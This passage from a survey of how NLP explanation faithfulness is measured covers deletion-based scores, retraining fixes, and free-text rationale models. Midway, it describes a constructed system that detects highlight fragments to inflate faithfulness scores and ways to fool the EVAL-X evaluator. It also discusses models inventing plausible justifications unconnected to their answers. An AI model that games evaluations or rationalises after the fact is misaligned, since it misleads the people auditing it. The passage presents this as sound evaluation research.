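The e-SNLI result also needs care because the dataset's texts average 16 tokens, so keeping the top 10% leaves one or two words from a pair of sentences that the model is supposed to compare. The score then depends heavily on what the model predicts from almost no text. DeYoung and colleagues called for more research on how to measure faithfulness and did not claim to have found the best measures.

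### How human highlights score

If people highlight good evidence and the two scores measure how good evidence is, human highlights should score well. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, using six datasets and four kinds of model. With RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT and the most accurate of the four, the comprehensiveness of human highlights ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5. On five of the six datasets, the highlights' sufficiency was worse with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or random forests, two much simpler methods. A more accurate classifier can therefore make the same highlights look less faithful.

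Four of their examples show different ways the scores can go wrong. The table converts their sufficiency figures to ERASER's direction, where lower is better. WikiAttack is a dataset of comments by Wikipedia editors, some of which contain personal attacks.

| Example | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER: a claim about the year an album came out | 0.995 | 0.224 | The annotator left out the album's title |
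| WikiAttack: a comment with two insults | 0.000 | 0.001 | The annotator marked only one insult |
| e-SNLI: a man sits on a couch, or is lying on it | 0.998 | 0.999 | The model had not learned how "sits" relates to "laying" |
| WikiAttack: a polite comment, with nothing highlighted | 0.029 | 0.000 | The model predicts "no attack" by default |

A low comprehensiveness score does not necessarily mean that the model ignored the highlighted words. In the comment with two insults, deleting one changed almost nothing because the other was enough for the same prediction. The polite comment shows the reverse problem, since an empty highlight gets an excellent sufficiency score.

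### Correcting for the model's default answer

Carton and colleagues dealt with the empty highlight by first measuring what the model predicts from an empty text. They call the result the null difference:

null difference = P(label | full text) − P(label | empty text)

They then rescale both scores by it. In ERASER's notation, their formulas reduce to:

normalized sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / null difference
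normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

Normalization limits both scores to the range from 0 to 1, and higher is now better for both. The polite comment's highlight is empty, so its sufficiency equals the null difference. Its normalized score is 1 − 0.029/0.029 = 0, which is correct because the highlight contains no text.

The correction can change the score a great deal. In the Spielberg example, suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.50 when it has no text. The null difference is then 0.40, and normalized sufficiency is 1 − 0.06/0.40 = 0.85. If the classifier instead gives "positive" 0.80 with no text, the null difference is only 0.10 and normalized sufficiency falls to 0.40. The raw score is 0.06 in both cases, but in the second the full text adds little confidence for the highlight to account for.

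In the real data, deleting the evidence on FEVER had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones, but this gap disappeared once Carton and colleagues corrected for the model's default answer. A similar gap between negative and positive film reviews remained after the correction, so the default answer could not explain it.

The correction has two weaknesses. An empty text is very unlike normal input, so the model's output for it may be arbitrary. The scores also depend on when training stops. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but normalized sufficiency and comprehensiveness kept changing. Carton and colleagues warn that such changes could determine which of two closely matched methods scores better.

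They also checked whether accuracy fell when probability did. On MultiRC, human highlights had an average sufficiency of 0.15, yet RoBERTa got more answers right from the highlights than from the full passages. On single sentences from film reviews, sufficiency was almost the same as on MultiRC, but accuracy fell. A model can assign lower probability to its answers on average while getting more of them right, so sufficiency is a poor guide to how useful the highlighted text is.

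A single score is also little help in understanding how the words in a highlight work together. Carton and colleagues studied this by removing random words from each human highlight, a few at a time, and tracking both scores. In film reviews, sufficiency declined slowly because the remaining praise or criticism was still enough to support the prediction. Comprehensiveness fell quickly because the words put back into the rest of the text were enough on their own to restore the prediction. This pattern indicates that the evidence was redundant. In e-SNLI, sufficiency fell quickly and comprehensiveness slowly, which suggests that the highlighted words were informative mainly in combination.

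### When the shortened text is unfamiliar

Deleting words removes information, but it also leaves broken text of a kind the model never saw in training. Many researchers had objected that these out-of-distribution inputs make the cause of a drop in confidence unclear. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought this objection needed a better argument. They point out that for one trained model, the cause is clear enough, because the output changed when the words were removed.

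Their own objection is about how people interpret the scores. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on accidents such as the random numbers training started from.

Hase and colleagues' clearest example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To test the importance of "lovely", an experimenter replaces it with BERT's placeholder for a hidden word. The input is now only the placeholder, which never appeared in the model's training data for this task. To use invented numbers, one copy of the model might happen to give the placeholder a 0.90 probability of being positive, and another copy 0.10. If both give "lovely" 0.95, its comprehensiveness is 0.05 for the first copy and 0.85 for the second, although both learned the same thing about the word. Hase and colleagues call such scores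 "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, because the scores don't mean what people expect them to mean.

To see how strange altered texts are to a model, they trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. They did this in five ways:

- cutting the words out, as ERASER does
- putting the placeholder in their place
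- replacing each word's internal representation with zeros
- blocking the model's attention to the words
- averaging the model's predictions over substitute words suggested by another model

All five methods removed the same words, so Hase and colleagues attribute differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar the resulting inputs were to the model. Blocking attention and using the placeholder lowered accuracy the least. With RoBERTa on film-review sentences, cutting words out lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention. With BERT on the same data, using zeros lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than using the placeholder. Averaging over substitutes, the most elaborate method, regularly resulted in accuracy more than ten points lower than the best method.

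### Training the model to expect missing words

A better choice of replacement only reduces the problem, so Hase and colleagues also changed the training. For every training text, they added a copy with the same label that kept only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. A model trained this way learns from data how much evidence a fragment provides. Accuracy on normal texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice of replacement method hardly mattered.

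The explanations' scores changed too. The table shows these scores, multiplied by 100, for SNLI, the set of sentence pairs that e-SNLI is built on. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each word along a path from an uninformative text to the real one. Anchors looks for a set of words that keeps the prediction the same when the other words vary. Random search tries many random highlights and keeps the one with the best score.

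| Method | Sufficiency, normal training | Sufficiency, new training | Comprehensiveness, normal training | Comprehensiveness, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |

Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME under normal training but worse under the new training. Most scores in the table also got worse under the new training. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness of random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6. Hase and colleagues think that high scores are easier to get from a normally trained model because some fragments push its confidence close to 0 or 1 for no good reason. They consider it a mistake to prefer such a model on the grounds that it seems easier to explain.

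Retraining the model is the best available remedy for a developer who can deploy the retrained version. It doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a finished model, because the retrained model may rely on different words.

An older alternative is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The experimenter deletes the supposedly important words from every training and test text, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on shortened texts, the shortened test texts are not unusual inputs for it. But ROAR tests a different model from the one being explained, and it scores a whole set of explanations rather than individual ones. It also undervalues redundant evidence, because the new model can learn to rely on whatever evidence is left.

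Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa on human highlights alone. On four of the six datasets, its accuracy was higher than that of a model trained on full texts and tested on highlights, with a significant gain on e-SNLI. Human highlights therefore seemed insufficient partly because the full-text model had not been trained on fragments.

### Raising the scores without improving the explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far unfamiliar inputs can distort the scores. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people try to maximize it. Their method relies on the fact that a highlight, or a text with its highlight missing, is easy to tell apart from a complete text. It works as follows:

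1. Take a trained classifier and a method for highlighting words.
2. For every training text, make one copy with only the highlight and another copy without it.
3. Train a second model, the case detector, to recognize whether an input is complete, a highlight for a particular label, or a text that has lost its highlight for a particular label. With two labels, there are five cases.
4. If the input is complete, pass it to the original classifier and return its answer.
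5. If it is a highlight for "positive", return "positive" with a probability of 1.
6. If it is a text that has lost its highlight for "positive", return "positive" with a probability of 0.

For the Spielberg review, the combined system still gives "positive" a probability of 0.90, and the highlight is unchanged. But the probability of "positive" is now 0 without the highlight and 1 on the highlight alone. Comprehensiveness therefore rises from 0.55 to 0.90 and sufficiency improves from 0.06 to −0.10, the best possible values for a prediction made with 0.90 confidence.

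The results on real data came close to this. The highlights contained the top 10% of words. In the table, lower sufficiency scores are better, as in ERASER.

| Dataset and method | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after | Sufficiency before | Sufficiency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews, attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Movie Reviews, integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
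| Movie Reviews, LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ, attention | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| BoolQ, integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | −0.08 | −0.26 |
| BoolQ, random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The F1 scores for predicting labels did not change on either dataset. On BoolQ, random highlights for the altered system scored far better than LIME's highlights for the original classifier. Sufficiency improved little on film reviews because the original classifier was already 85.8% confident, on average, when it saw only the highlights.

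The attack requires control of the model, and nobody would build such a system by accident. It is therefore not a concern for a researcher who compares several highlighting methods on one fixed classifier, but it is a concern when a company reports scores for its own model or a leaderboard compares different models. The experiment also implies that, even without an attack, two models that behave identically on every real text can have very different scores, because normal training does not teach a model how to treat fragments.

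A highlighting method can also optimize for high scores without changing the model. Hase and colleagues used the simplest approach, a random search usually limited to about 1,000 model runs per explanation. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, adjust a mask step by step to make the label more probable given the selected words and less probable given the rest.

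They know that this kind of optimization can lead to inputs on which networks behave unpredictably. To limit this risk, they add random noise and favor connected passages. They also replace hidden words with padding, the filler used to make texts equal in length, because models learn in training to ignore it. These precautions are sensible, but when a method directly optimizes the two scores, a good result mainly shows that the optimization worked. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from another test.

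### A separate evaluator and how to fool it

Jethani and colleagues use EVAL-X, the independent evaluator described earlier, to expose codes. They train it on inputs with random parts missing, so it also avoids the problem of unfamiliar fragments. ROAR can't expose codes reliably because a model retrained on the selected words can learn the code too. On chest X-rays, one jointly trained method's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X.

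Hsia and colleagues found two ways around this test on film reviews. The first requires only the training data:

1. Count how often each word occurs in positive reviews and in negative ones.
2. Run the ordinary classifier on a new review to get its predicted label.
3. Highlight the words in the review that are most typical of that label.

Suppose "enjoyed" occurs in 20% of positive reviews and 8% of negative ones, a ratio of 2.5, while "thin" has a ratio of 0.5. For a positive prediction, this procedure picks "enjoyed" ahead of "thin", whatever role either word played. EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy on such highlights with ten words per review and 92.4% with 100, compared with the original classifier's 92.5%. Hsia and colleagues treat a drop of 10% or more as a sign of a code, so both sets of highlights passed.

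The second way is to query the evaluator directly. After getting the classifier's prediction, the method looks for any one word from which EVAL-X predicts the same label, and highlights it. With a copy of EVAL-X, this works perfectly whenever the review contains such a word. To test the method without a copy, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations on the same data and combined their votes. With 100 words per review, the real evaluator was then 91.0% accurate.

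It is debatable whether the first method produces a code at all. "Enjoyed" is evidence that a review is positive, and EVAL-X correctly scores it as evidence. But the only part of the classifier that affects the highlight is its final answer. A high EVAL-X score therefore shows that the words support the label, but it can't show that the classifier used them. Hase and colleagues similarly object that an evaluator separate from the model may not reflect what the model does. EVAL-X can still detect crude codes, such as the single pixels that identified digits.

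### Does the way of removing words change the ranking?

If scores depend on how a model reacts to damaged text, they need a reference point. An experiment by Chrysostomou and Aletras provides a good reason to use random highlights. They trained BERT on one kind of review and tested explanations of its predictions on other kinds. They expected the explanations to become less faithful, but many of the scores improved.

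For a model trained on Yelp business reviews, the DeepLift method's normalized comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp and 0.23 on IMDB film reviews. But the score for random highlights also rose, from 0.12 to 0.19, so DeepLift's lead was 0.04 on both datasets. In another test, with a model trained on musical instrument reviews and applied to grocery reviews, random highlights scored 0.27 and attention scored 0.22. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method on unfamiliar text only if it beats random highlights, and trusting it more the larger its lead. Attention weights multiplied by their gradients beat random highlights in every test.

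Work on images supports the same precaution. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that removing random pixels also changes predictions, and it uses that result as a lower bound. A random baseline shows how much of a score comes from damaging the input in general, but not whether a particular method has found words whose removal is unusually damaging for the wrong reason.

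Recent results differ on how much the method of removal matters. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, the same two explanation methods always did best in deletion tests, but their order depended on what replaced the deleted parts. The study chose blocking attention as the most principled option, which is also one of the two that Hase and colleagues had recommended for text. Kamp and colleagues got similar sufficiency scores whether they cut words out or masked them, for all four of their small language models. But they were scoring human highlights, and similar averages don't guarantee that explanation methods with close scores would rank in the same order.

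Another approach replaces all-or-nothing deletion with random deletion, using each word's importance score as the probability of keeping it. A word with a score of 0.9, for example, has a 90% chance of being kept. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this approach while testing explanations of the Llama and Mistral language models.

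Suppose one method gives three words the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.81, 0.64 and 0.25. Both methods rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 2.2 words on average and the second only 1.7. The first is likely to do better on sufficiency just because it keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan therefore raise each method's scores to whatever power makes their average equal to a chosen target. Squaring the first set gives the second, so the two methods would now tie.

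With this correction, Huang and Chan's own method did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. The gentler deletion may not be very gentle, because it replaces each removed word with zeros, which was among the more disruptive options in Hase and colleagues' tests.

Some disagreement would remain even if researchers solved the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the two scores measure different things. Suppose a model gives the review "Not bad, and the ending is lovely" a 0.90 probability of being positive.

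| Highlight | Probability without it | Probability from it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the ending is lovely" | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| "Not" | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The longer phrase is better on sufficiency and the single word is better on comprehensiveness. These numbers are invented, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals can occur between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure, infidelity. Infidelity compares the change in output predicted by the importance scores with the actual change. If the predicted drop is 0.40 and the actual drop is 0.55, the error is 0.15² = 0.0225. Infidelity is the average of such errors over many altered inputs.

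Shanklin and colleagues conclude that choosing a measure involves three decisions that are not neutral or purely technical: which altered inputs count, what result counts in an explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. The purpose of the explanation has to justify each decision. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must list the principal reasons. They examined a procedure that a bank had proposed for choosing those reasons, and found that the legal setting supported some of the bank's decisions but left others open.

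Someone checking whether a hiring model relies on an applicant's name mainly needs to know how the model's output changes when the name is removed, which is closer to what comprehensiveness measures. A doctor who asks whether the highlighted part of a report is enough for the model to reach its diagnosis is asking about sufficiency.

For models that generate text, the experimenter also has to decide which output to score. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that a test must alter the parts of the input the explanation covers and re-score the specific output the explanation is meant to account for. If an explanation is about one word in a long answer, a change elsewhere in the answer is not evidence for or against it.

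### What someone can conclude from a score

A high comprehensiveness score shows only that removing these words in this way made this model less confident. The score is more informative when compared with a random baseline. On ERASER's film reviews, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by an average of 0.187, while deleting random words lowered it by 0.058. The difference of 0.129 is the part that depends on LIME's choice of words. It is good evidence that those words affected the output, although some of them may have mattered only because removing them left unusually confusing text.

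A bad comprehensiveness score counts against a claim that the highlighted words were necessary, or that the highlight contains all the evidence. It does not show that the model ignored those words, as the comment with two insults illustrates.

A good sufficiency score means that the model is about as confident with the highlight alone as with the full text. Before attributing this to the highlight, a researcher should check that an empty text and random highlights of the same length score clearly worse. Even then, the model may have relied on something else when it had the full text, as the invented film-review classifier relied on "Spielberg".

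A sufficiency score may be bad because the highlight lacks essential evidence, because its words need their context, or because the model handles incomplete texts poorly. If the score improves greatly after the model is trained on incomplete texts, its unfamiliarity with them was probably part of the problem.

If a highlight does no better than random words on either test, and this holds for more than one way of removing words, there is little reason to believe it shows what the model relied on. Small differences between highlighting methods are credible only if they also hold when words are removed in a different way. A comprehensiveness of 0.55 for one model and 0.40 for another doesn't show that the first model's explanations are more faithful, since the models may react differently to text with missing words.

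## How do models justify answers in their own words, and are the words tied to the answer?

Highlights, and the deletion tests used to score them, are little help when the reason for an answer is not in the text. For example, the CoS-E question about eating a hamburger with friends offers the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". Highlighting "hamburger with friends" would not explain why "have fun" is the right answer. The annotator had to add that such a meal usually "indicates a good time".

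Rajani and colleagues measured how much each kind of rationale helps a model answer questions. When they replaced each CoS-E question with the words people had highlighted in it, BERT chose the right one of three answers 53.0% of the time. With the written explanation instead, it reached 84.5%. This overstates the advantage of free text, because many of the explanations named the answer. When they gave BERT the question and used only explanations that shared no word with any of the choices, about 23% of the total, it scored 67.6%, compared with 63.8% for the question alone and 70.0% for the question and highlights.

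### Explaining after the answer or before it

Camburu and colleagues built two kinds of model for e-SNLI. In the first, a recurrent network reads the premise and the hypothesis, and a classifier picks the label. Another component then writes an explanation one word at a time, starting from that label. When the label was right, only 34.7% of the explanations were correct.

The second kind reverses the order. One network writes an explanation from the two sentences, and a separately trained network picks the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%, but 64.3% of the explanations were now correct. The order accounts for only part of this gain, because Camburu and colleagues selected the first model for its labels and the second for its explanations, and the second also used attention. Without attention, 49.8% of its explanations were correct.

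This design works only if the label can be inferred from the explanation, and it usually can. A network trained to guess labels from human explanations was right 96.8% of the time. But some explanations fit more than one label. If the premise is that a woman is in the park, "A woman is a person" can explain both why it follows that a person is there and why the premise contradicts the claim that nobody is there.

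Camburu and colleagues concluded that explaining first gives more grounds to trust that a correct label was reached for the right reasons. The guarantee resembles that of a select-then-predict model, since the second network reads only the explanation, and it has the same loophole. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, point out that the first network has to work out the label before it can argue for it. Explanations in e-SNLI also tend to have a different form for each label, such as "X implies Y" for entailment. The second network may need only to recognize the form, in which case the explanation just encodes a label the first network has already chosen.

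In the original study, a network that saw only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right, because words such as "sleeping" are common in contradictions. A similar network wrote only about seven correct explanations out of 100. This counts in favor of the explanations, because a correct explanation is harder to produce by a shortcut than a correct label, but it may still have had no influence on the label.

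### CAGE: explanations as extra input

Rajani and colleagues used generated explanations mainly to improve accuracy. In their system, CAGE, an early OpenAI language model called GPT learns from human examples to write an explanation when given a question, its answer choices and the words "commonsense says". BERT then scores each choice using the question and the generated explanation, and picks the highest-scoring one.

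CAGE raised accuracy from 63.8% to 72.6% on the first version of the dataset. On the harder version, which has five choices instead of three, it scored 55.7%, slightly below the 56.7% for BERT without explanations.

The explanations had some influence on BERT's answers. When Rajani and colleagues rewrote them to be misleading for 50 questions, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, well below the 50% baseline. But BERT's answers did not always follow the explanations. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, the generated explanation was "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens". "Dresser drawers" was one of the choices, but BERT picked a different one, so anyone who read the explanation as the reason for its answer would have been wrong.

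### NILE: an argument for every label

Kumar and Talukdar designed their system, NILE, so that they could test whether its answer depended on the explanations. It uses three copies of the language model GPT-2, each trained to write explanations for one e-SNLI label, whether or not that label is right. RoBERTa then takes the two sentences and all three explanations as input and chooses the best-supported label. An explanation for a wrong label may be plainly false, such as "A dog is a cat", and one version of NILE can count that as evidence for the opposite label.

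In the simplest version, RoBERTa scores each explanation separately. If it ignored the explanations, all three labels would get the same score, so it has to use them in some way. But it could recognize an entailment explanation by its form, then decide whether entailment holds from the two sentences alone, without using the explanation's content.

Kumar and Talukdar tested for this by replacing each explanation with a random one written for the same label but a different pair of sentences. They also trained a second version on extra examples in which the explanation had the right form but belonged to another pair. The table gives accuracy for both versions.

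| What RoBERTa received | Ordinary training | Training with mismatched explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences and their own explanations | 91.6% | 91.3% |
| Sentences only | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| Explanations only | 69.4% | 46.1% |
| Sentences and mismatched explanations | 88.1% | 35.3% |

With ordinary training, mismatched explanations lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points, so their content hardly mattered. After the extra training, they lowered accuracy to about the level of guessing.

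The deletion tests would have been misleading. Removing the explanations reduced both versions to guessing, as this design guarantees. The explanations alone predicted the label better in the first version, so it scored higher on sufficiency even though its answers depended less on their content. The second version was trained on the same kind of mismatch as the test, so its good result is less impressive. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that it may have learned other shortcuts. They could find and fix this one only because they could swap the explanations and see whether the answer changed.

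### WT5: one model for both

In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained two sizes of T5, with 220 million and 11 billion parameters, to add an explanation to the label whenever the word "explain" came before the input. For a film review that complains about the acting, the target output is "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Without "explain", the model gives only the label.

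The larger model reached 92.3% accuracy on e-SNLI. Human raters judged that 90% of its explanations supported the label, compared with 78% of those written by people. Even with only 100 human explanations as examples, it produced explanations for e-SNLI that were closer in wording to the human ones than those of the 2018 models.

These results show how well WT5 learned to write like the annotators, who knew nothing about how it chooses a label. Narang and colleagues called their approach "only a surface-level improvement of interpretability", and they also gave the warning quoted earlier that such a model could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

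The table compares the five designs. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* similarly distinguishes "rationalizing" models, which explain a given answer, from "reasoning" models, which write an explanation without being given an answer.

| Design | Answer supplied to the explainer | Basis for the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, label first | The predicted label | The two sentences |
| e-SNLI, explanation first | None | The explanation alone |
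| CAGE | None | The question and the explanation |
| NILE | Each label in turn | The two sentences and three explanations |
| WT5 | The model's own answer | The input |

WT5 writes its answer before its explanation, so the explanation's wording cannot affect the answer. The explanation can be informative only if the processing that led to the answer also shaped the explanation.

### Does a good explanation have to be sufficient?

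Wiegreffe and colleagues compared a self-rationalizing model like WT5 with a pipeline, in which one model writes a rationale and a second model answers from it. To test whether human rationales were sufficient to predict the answer, they first trained one predictor on the rationales alone and another on the rationales plus the input. They then gave the rationale-only predictor the rationales the two systems wrote. For CoS-E, the predictors always saw the answer choices. The table shows the predictors' accuracy.

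| Dataset | Human rationale alone | Human rationale and input | Self-rationalizing model's rationale alone | Pipeline's rationale alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.7% | 98.7% | 90.5% | 89.1% |
| CoS-E 1.0, three choices | 84.8% | 90.4% | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| CoS-E 1.11, five choices | 68.6% | 80.8% | 53.2% | 45.5% |

On e-SNLI, where annotators had been asked for explanations that would make sense without the two sentences, human rationales were nearly sufficient. On CoS-E 1.11, adding the question raised accuracy by 12 points. People had written those rationales to go with a question, so removing it changes the predictor's task. Given only the sentence about a hamburger with friends, the predictor has to guess what was asked, and "tasty" is also a reasonable thing to associate with a hamburger.

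Some of the 12-point gap has other causes. About a fifth of the explanations in CoS-E 1.11 are unrelated filler, which is unlikely to be sufficient. A model that saw only the question got 61.8% right, so adding the question can also help because the model can often answer without the rationale. But the gap was still 5.6 points on version 1.0, where Wiegreffe and colleagues did not see the same noise problem.

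The argument against requiring sufficiency does not depend on the exact size of the gap. An insufficient highlight may be missing words the model needed, but a free-text rationale may be insufficient only because it doesn't repeat the question. Requiring sufficiency would penalize the hamburger explanation and favor "The answer is 'have fun'", which explains nothing. It would also favor pipelines, because their design forces the answer to come from the rationale alone.

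Pipelines' rationales pointed to the right answer less often than the self-rationalizing model's, by about eight points on both versions of CoS-E. The first model in a pipeline has to infer the answer without having been trained to give one. It can learn to do this from e-SNLI, which has about 549,000 training examples and three labels, but CoS-E has fewer than 10,000 examples, and its answer choices change from question to question. On CoS-E 1.11, the whole pipeline was 45.5% accurate, the self-rationalizing model 55.6%, and a model trained only to answer 61.8%.

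These figures measure how well a rationale indicates the right answer, which may not be the answer the model gave, so they do not show that the self-rationalizing model's explanations are more faithful. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that the model's answers and rationales were connected at all.

### Do the answer and the explanation fail together?

The first test, robustness equivalence, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the numbers that represent each input word. If the model's answers change while its rationales remain good, or the reverse, the two are probably not closely connected.

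Wiegreffe and colleagues tracked the answers by counting how many changed and how many were still right. For the rationales, they needed an automatic score:

rationale quality = accuracy with input and rationale − accuracy with input alone

Both terms measure how often a separate model finds the right answer. On CoS-E 1.11, human rationales scored about 19 points (80.8 − 61.8). The self-rationalizing model's rationales scored about −6 even without noise, because a rationale for a wrong answer can mislead the separate model.

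On CoS-E 1.0, accuracy fell most as the noise variance rose from 15 to 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20. The hamburger question followed the same pattern. At a variance of 10, the model still answered "have fun" and explained that "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At 20, it answered with fragments of the question and gave the explanation "a hamburger is a hamburger". Results on the other two datasets were similar, so the model passed.

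The test is not very demanding, because enough noise will ruin any network's output. At high noise levels, the model often failed to produce the marker that separates the answer from the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues counted these cases as wrong answers. The two measures are also linked, because when noise causes more wrong answers, rationales that faithfully support those answers lower the quality score. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can come from either bad rationales or bad answers.

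### Do they depend on the same words?

The second test, feature importance agreement, starts by using gradients to measure how strongly each input word affects the output. Because the model writes its answer and rationale as one text, the total splits into two parts:

importance of an input word = its effect on the answer + its effect on the rationale

Each part is a sum over the relevant output words, so every input word gets one score for the answer and another for the rationale. The procedure is then as follows:

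1. Rank the input words by their importance for the answer.
2. Hide the top 10%, 20% or 30% of them in all the training and test examples.
3. Train a new model on the altered data and measure the quality of its rationales.
4. Compare the result with hiding the same number of random words.
5. Repeat the process in the other direction, hiding the words that matter most for the rationale and measuring the accuracy of the answers.

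This is the "remove and retrain" method described earlier, applied across the two outputs. Wiegreffe and colleagues first checked that hiding the words ranked as important for one output damaged that output more than hiding random words did. They then found that hiding these words also damaged the other output more than hiding random words did, in both directions and on all three datasets. Hiding the words that mattered for the rationale reduced accuracy less than hiding those that mattered for the answer, so the overlap was only partial.

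Beating random words is a weak test, because "hamburger" and "friends" are likely to matter for almost anything a model does with that question, while "a" and "with" are not.

Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation must pass both tests, because a rationale unconnected to the answer could not describe how the model reached it. But an unfaithful explanation can also pass. Suppose a model labels the invented film review positive because of the name "Spielberg", then writes, "The reviewer enjoyed Spielberg's film." Heavy noise would ruin both the label and the explanation, and the name would be important for both. The model would pass, although the reviewer's enjoyment did not affect the label. A model that picks an answer and then invents a justification should do well on these tests, because its justification depends on its answer.

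### Can the quality score be trusted?

The noise test and half of the word-importance test rely on the rationale quality score. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, examined scores of this kind, which are meant to show how consistent a rationale is with a model's answer. They proposed three requirements:

- The highest score should go to a "rationale" that simply restates the model's answer, because nothing could be more consistent with it.
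- The score should stay the same when the wording of that restatement changes but its meaning does not, and it should change when the meaning does.
- The score for restating the answer should not depend on how accurate the model is.

No existing score met all three requirements. The type that Wiegreffe and colleagues used was the best overall at detecting changes in meaning, but it did badly on the other two for e-SNLI. Restating the model's answer earned an average of −1.7 points, and the score differed by about 20 points between examples the model got right and examples it got wrong. That difference is a problem for the noise test, which changes the model's accuracy by design.

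Chan and colleagues blamed pretraining, because the separate model that computes the score had already learned a lot about language and the world, which made it hard to isolate what the rationale contributed. They replaced it with a model trained from random parameters to predict the explained model's answers. On e-SNLI, restating the answer then scored 54.8 points, and the difference between right and wrong examples fell to about two points.

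Part of that improvement is easy to get because a weaker model has more room to improve. If a model can already predict 90% of the answers from the input alone, a rationale can add at most ten percentage points. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker model is also less likely to process the input the way the explained model does.

They tried the same idea with five annotators, who predicted a model's answers to 50 CoS-E questions, once in plain English and once with every letter shifted by one, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". The cipher stopped them from using what they knew about the world. Seeing the model's answer improved their predictions by 51.6 points in plain English and 71.6 points in cipher.

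Under the first requirement, the best possible rationale for the hamburger question is "have fun". That is reasonable for a measure of consistency, but it shows that measuring consistency tells us little about the reasons for an answer. Chan and colleagues concluded that research should move beyond such scores.

### Explanations that contradict each other

Another approach is to compare the explanations a model gives for related inputs. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, searched for contradictions in the explanations of the 2018 model that explains first and then predicts. For each pair of sentences in the e-SNLI test set, they did the following:

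1. Get the model's explanation and write statements that contradict it, by deleting "not" or by switching to the typical form for another label. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously", for example, becomes "Eat implies sleep".
2. Give each statement and the original premise to a second network, trained to work backwards from an explanation to a hypothesis.
3. Give the original model the same premise with this new hypothesis.
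4. Count a success if its explanation exactly matches one of the contradictory statements.

One premise described a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted "entailment" and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it predicted "contradiction" and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

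The search began from 9,824 test examples and found 1,044 contradictory pairs, 540 of them distinct. The researchers checked 100 of these and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic pairs and a success rate of 4.5%. This rate probably underestimates how often the model can be made to contradict itself, because the search counted only exact matches. Still, such cases are not obvious, since the researchers found none when they looked by hand.

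A contradiction means that something is wrong, but the explanations may still be faithful. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a system that answers questions about a picture of a dog. When asked whether there is an animal, it answers yes because there is a dog, but when asked whether there is a husky, it answers no because there is no dog. The system may have detected the dog only the first time, in which case both explanations are faithful and the error is in its perception. The snowboarding model's absurd explanation gives even less reason to assume unfaithfulness, since the model's label came from the explanation alone.

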